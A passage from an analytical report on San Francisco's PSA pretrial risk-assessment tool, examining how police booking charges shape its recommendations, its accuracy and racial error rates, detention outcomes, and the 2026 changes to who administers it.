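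The incentive to overbook existed before the PSA, since the bail schedule already tied bail to the booking charge. The PSA may give that charge more credibility. Lum and colleagues worry that judges will be less sceptical of the PSA's recommendation than of the officer's charge, even when the recommendation depends on the charge.

### Remedies and their limits

Staff cannot wait for conviction charges, because by then the pretrial period is over. Lum and colleagues therefore look for ways to catch weak charges earlier. One is to have a defence advocate point out charges with little evidence while staff are still preparing the assessment. They concede this may be hard, since the police have usually not written their report by then.

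The deadline for staff used to be 18 hours after the jail confirmed a person's identity, according to Skog and Lacoe. Since early 2020, under the judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the Buffin case, it has been eight hours if the person is eligible for release before arraignment. But the judge has until the 18-hour mark to decide. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Resolution No. 334-26* (2026) lists the police incident report among the papers that go to the court with the PSA. An advocate with the same papers might have several hours to challenge a weak charge before the judge rules, but that would be too late to change the assessment unless staff ran it again.

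People qualify for this fast review only if their booking charge is not on a state list of serious offences. Someone booked on a more serious charge can therefore lose both the fast review and a milder recommendation.

Lum and colleagues also suggest tracking the ratio of more serious to less serious charges for similar conduct, over time and across groups, including racial groups. A jump in robbery bookings relative to theft bookings might mean that officers were choosing charges to influence the tool's recommendations, or that more thieves were using force. A change in the ratio could therefore only help identify bookings to investigate.

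Another proposal is to measure how often each officer's unproven charges made a recommendation stricter, and to hold officers accountable if this happens systematically. Lum and colleagues think this could make officers more cautious about serious charges in general, with benefits beyond the PSA. However, the study's roughly 1,690 cases are probably too few to judge most individual officers. More recent data would help, since staff completed 8,134 assessments in 2025, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026). A fair comparison would also need to account for officers' assignments, because some charges, such as domestic violence, can fail even after a sound arrest.

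The easiest remedy is to tell judges which parts of a recommendation are policy. San Francisco's judges seem open to more information. Harvard Kennedy School's *Advancing Pretrial Justice* reports that they asked for charts showing risk scores alongside the share of people who avoided a new arrest. But a judge who understands that the robbery exclusion is a policy choice still doesn't know whether a particular robbery charge will hold up. The judge could give every exclusion slightly less weight, but that would help people with inflated charges no more than people with accurate ones.

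### Do violent booking charges predict violence?

Lum and colleagues argue that the serious charges in the framework do not necessarily indicate higher risk. For violent charges, the best local evidence suggests that they do. Skog and Lacoe's 2021 validation followed 9,881 people released before their cases ended and checked who was arrested again. Their institute, the California Policy Lab, receives general funding from Arnold Ventures, but they did not seek its support for this work. The table gives the share who avoided a new arrest for a violent offence, by the factors behind the violence flag.

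| Factor | With the factor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Violent booking charge | 69% | 87% |
| Violent booking charge and aged 20 or younger | 66% | 82% |
| Two or more prior violent convictions | 72% | 85% (no such convictions) |
| One prior violent conviction | 77% | 85% (no such convictions) |
| Pending charge | 80% | 83% |
| Any prior conviction | 81% | 85% |

Of the flag's inputs, the booking charge makes the largest difference. The odds of avoiding a new violent arrest were about 2.2 to 1 for people with a violent booking charge and 6.7 to 1 for everyone else, an odds ratio of 0.33. The ratio was 0.32 when Skog and Lacoe included the other factors in the model, so the booking charge is not a stand-in for a long record. Dropping it would therefore remove the flag's most informative input.

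This is a serious argument for using the charge, but it doesn't show that unproven charges predict anything. Skog and Lacoe left out arrests for which prosecutors filed no charges, and they did not separate violent charges that led to a conviction from those that did not. In principle, the proven charges could account for the whole difference.

A rough calculation suggests that this is unlikely. Suppose half of the violent charges were unproven, and the people facing them had new violent arrests at the same 13% rate as people booked on non-violent charges. The other half would then need a rate of 49% to bring the overall rate to 31%. That is well above the 36% rate for people with the tool's violence flag, which is meant to identify the most dangerous people. If only a third of the charges were unproven, the required rate would be 40%. It seems more likely that unproven violent charges carry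 some information about later arrests.

However, Skog and Lacoe measured later arrests, not later violence. They counted a new arrest as violent if its charge was on the PSA's list, so police officers' choice of charge affects both the input and the outcome. Someone who lives where officers tend to write down assault for a scuffle is more likely to have a violent booking charge now and another one later. The two charges would be correlated even if people there were no more violent than anyone else.

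A 2026 dispute showed how much results can depend on the outcome measured. According to figures from the Sheriff's Office, 94% of people under pretrial supervision in 2025 were not arraigned on a new charge or a probation or parole violation. The San Francisco Superior Court counted new arrests instead and found that 69.5% of cases had none. Part of the gap arose because the court did not know when each person's supervision ended and assumed that it lasted until the case closed. But many arrests never lead to an arraignment, and a tool that predicts arrests also predicts these arrests.

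The validation also treats violent charges as one broad category, so it doesn't show that a robbery or escape charge justifies an automatic Release Not Recommended. Lum and colleagues object partly on grounds of fairness, which predictive accuracy doesn't settle, because a charge that prosecutors later drop may have predictive value and still be a poor reason to keep someone in jail.

### The flag's errors by race

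Judges see only a yes-or-no flag, which carries less information than the points behind it. Skog and Lacoe found that the points scored 0.66 and the flag 0.57 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect prediction. They also compared the flag's errors across racial groups.

| | Black | Latinx | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| New violent arrest, among people with the flag | 36% | 37% | 35% |
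| Had the flag, among people with no new violent arrest | 14% | 4% | 8% |
| Had no flag, among people with a new violent arrest | 74% | 85% | 76% |

In every group, a little over a third of flagged people had a new violent arrest. But among people who had no such arrest, Black people were more than three times as likely as Latinx people, and nearly twice as likely as White people, to have been flagged.

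These two results are compatible because the groups had different arrest rates. About 23% of Black people in the sample had a new violent arrest, compared with about 15% of Latinx and White people. When a flag is equally reliable for two groups, the group with the higher arrest rate will usually have more false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on why the arrest rates differ, and a validation study cannot separate the effects of conduct from those of policing.

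Overbooking may add to the false alarms, since almost every flag depends on a violent booking charge. Skog and Lacoe do not report the share of wrongly flagged people whose violent charge failed in court, which would connect this validation to the 2020 study.

### What a stricter recommendation costs

Judges detained most people with a Release Not Recommended result through the first arraignment, but many were released later. People with that recommendation made up 36% of everyone released before their case ended. They were 27% of those released to the usual pretrial supervision and 59% of those released by other routes, such as electronic monitoring or a treatment court. People released by other routes spent a median of 17 days in custody, compared with just under three days for people released to the usual supervision. For many people, then, a stricter recommendation probably means days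 or weeks in jail rather than detention until the case ends.

The consequences may be more serious for some people. Compared with people recommended for No Active Supervision, those with a Release Not Recommended result were about 34 percentage points more likely to stay in jail until their case ended. The gap was 16 points for Assertive Case Management and eight for Minimum Supervision. These figures don't show that the recommendation caused the detention, because a judge who sees a robbery charge and a long record might detain the person without any tool.

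A trial that randomly assigned the PSA to judges or cases could separate the two explanations. The California Policy Lab's *Evaluation and Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* describes a planned study of whether the tool reduced time in custody and how it affected racial disparities in detention. Even if done well, that study would measure the effect of the tool as a whole, while the effect of overbooking depends on the charge rules.

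Skog and Lacoe found that Black people were about three percentage points more likely than White people to be detained for the whole period. After they adjusted for the recommendation, the gap was less than one point and not statistically significant. If judges were treating people with the same recommendation alike, fair booking charges matter even more, because errors in the recommendation would affect who was detained.

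The March 2026 report by Kotlaja and colleagues covered 19,308 filed cases. After adjustment for factors including the seriousness and number of charges, Black people had 41% higher odds of detention than White people, a difference of about four percentage points in probability. This seems at first to conflict with the earlier evidence, but Kotlaja and colleagues did not have PSA scores and had only limited data on criminal records, which account for much of those scores.

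They had no data for studying arrests or officers' choice of charges. Their adjustment for charges may also hide part of the problem. If police book Black people on more serious charges for the same conduct, comparing people with equally serious charges removes that difference from the result.

In their counts, 2,193 of the 11,111 cases with complete records, or about one in five, involved someone who was detained and then neither diverted nor convicted. The report also gives a figure of about 40% for this group, which does not match its own count. Faddoul and colleagues note that in 2014–2015, before the city adopted the PSA, San Francisco spent over $3.2 million on jailing people who were never charged or whose charges were dropped or dismissed.

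### Changes to the rules after the pilot

After the pilot, San Francisco gave booking charges more influence. In September 2017 it added two offences to the exclusion list: possession of a firearm by someone legally barred from having one, and assault with intent to commit mayhem or certain sex offences. In July 2019 it added five more firearm charges. During the pilot, staff had not always treated merely having a gun as enough for a bump-up. Under the new rules, some people booked only for that were automatically rated Release Not Recommended.

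Researchers could use these dates to test whether officers were gaming the tool. If officers were, bookings for the newly listed offences should have risen relative to similar offences soon after each change. Researchers could also check whether judges began releasing fewer people booked on those charges. A police campaign against guns could distort the results, but the comparison would still be more informative than a single year of data.

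Arnold Ventures replaced the four-step framework with the Release Conditions Matrix. The matrix has no Release Not Recommended result, because state law decides who is eligible for detention and the matrix applies only after a judge has decided to release someone. Exclusions and bump-ups are no longer formal steps, though a jurisdiction can include similar rules as "additional guidance". The *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* notes that many places want the type or seriousness of the charge to count.

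Under such a matrix, an unproven robbery charge could still lead to closer supervision, but not to advice against release. That would reduce the harm from overbooking without making the charges more accurate. Skog and Lacoe reported in 2021 that San Francisco still used the old framework.

### The PSA under two district attorneys

Boudin still had prosecutors consider the PSA, despite his own study. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office directive *Pretrial Detention and Release Conditions* (2020), which took effect on 22 January, required the prosecutor charging a case to consider the PSA along with police reports and other available information. Boudin kept this requirement in the office's *Pretrial Release Conditions and Detention Policy* (2022).

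Under the 2020 directive, a Release Not Recommended result based on an inflated charge was not enough for prosecutors to request detention. They could seek detention at arraignment only for felonies involving violence, threats of great bodily harm or sexual assault, unless the person had another open case, a warrant or a similar complication. They also needed a senior colleague's approval and clear and convincing evidence that release would probably lead to great bodily harm or flight. They could not ask for money bail.

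The directive did not tell prosecutors what to do when they had just dropped the charge on which the recommendation was based. The charging prosecutor is the first official to know that the recommendation may be out of date, so the directive should have included a line asking prosecutors to tell the judge.

Brooke Jenkins, Boudin's successor, replaced the policy. The San Francisco District Attorney's Office's *Pre-Trial Release and Detention* (2023) directs prosecutors to weigh safety, the seriousness of the charge, and the person's record and likelihood of appearing in court. It neither mentions the PSA nor forbids prosecutors to use it.

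### Who runs the assessments in 2026

Until 2026, the San Francisco Pretrial Diversion Project, a nonprofit, prepared the assessments under a contract with the Sheriff's Office. The San Francisco Superior Court (2026) announced in a news release of 28 May that it would end the partnership and use the city's Adult Probation Department, a law enforcement agency, instead. The court complained of inaccurate reports on people under supervision and said the nonprofit had refused to hand over financial records. Vân Neely (2026) reports in *New data complicates decision to replace SF pretrial services* that the city was paying the nonprofit $8 million a year, while the department's version would cost $12.7 million.

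The Board of Supervisors approved a new three-year contract with the nonprofit on 2 June. But *S.F.’s trailblazing pretrial program is closing. Its replacement isn’t ready* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026) reported that by late September the nonprofit was winding down and had mostly stopped taking new clients, and no replacement was ready. Earlier that month, *S.F. jail count plummets to lowest level since pandemic years* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026) reported that the jail population was falling despite a rise in arrests.

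The dispute also drew attention to how little the assessments are checked. The Sheriff's Office had reviewed 22 of them and rated them 98% accurate. The court objected that the sample was 0.27% of a year's total. A larger sample would give a better estimate of clerical errors, but a correctly completed form can still contain a charge that the facts do not support.

State law requires a broader check. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release*, agencies had to validate their tools by July 2021 and must revalidate them at least every three years, so San Francisco's next validation was due by mid-2024. In March 2026, Kotlaja and colleagues were still citing the 2021 validation. The state's own validation studies are of limited help because they cover counties in a pilot programme, and San Francisco is not on the Judicial Council of California's (2024) list of participants.

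San Francisco still intends to use the PSA. The court announced that the Adult Probation Department would use it to make recommendations before arraignment. The department's early 2026 job advertisement, *Pretrial Assistant Program Manager Monitoring & Assessment (1823)*, describes a manager who would oversee "PSA operations" and the automation of assessments. Automation could end the inconsistencies that Lum and colleagues found among staff. It would also make it easy for the department to rerun an assessment once prosecutors have decided on charges.

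It is unclear whether the exclusions and bump-ups are still in force. The last firm confirmation is from 2021. Skog and Lacoe mention that the nonprofit asked Arnold Ventures for help with changes after seeing their first results. The court's 2026 announcement names the tool but does not describe the local rules.
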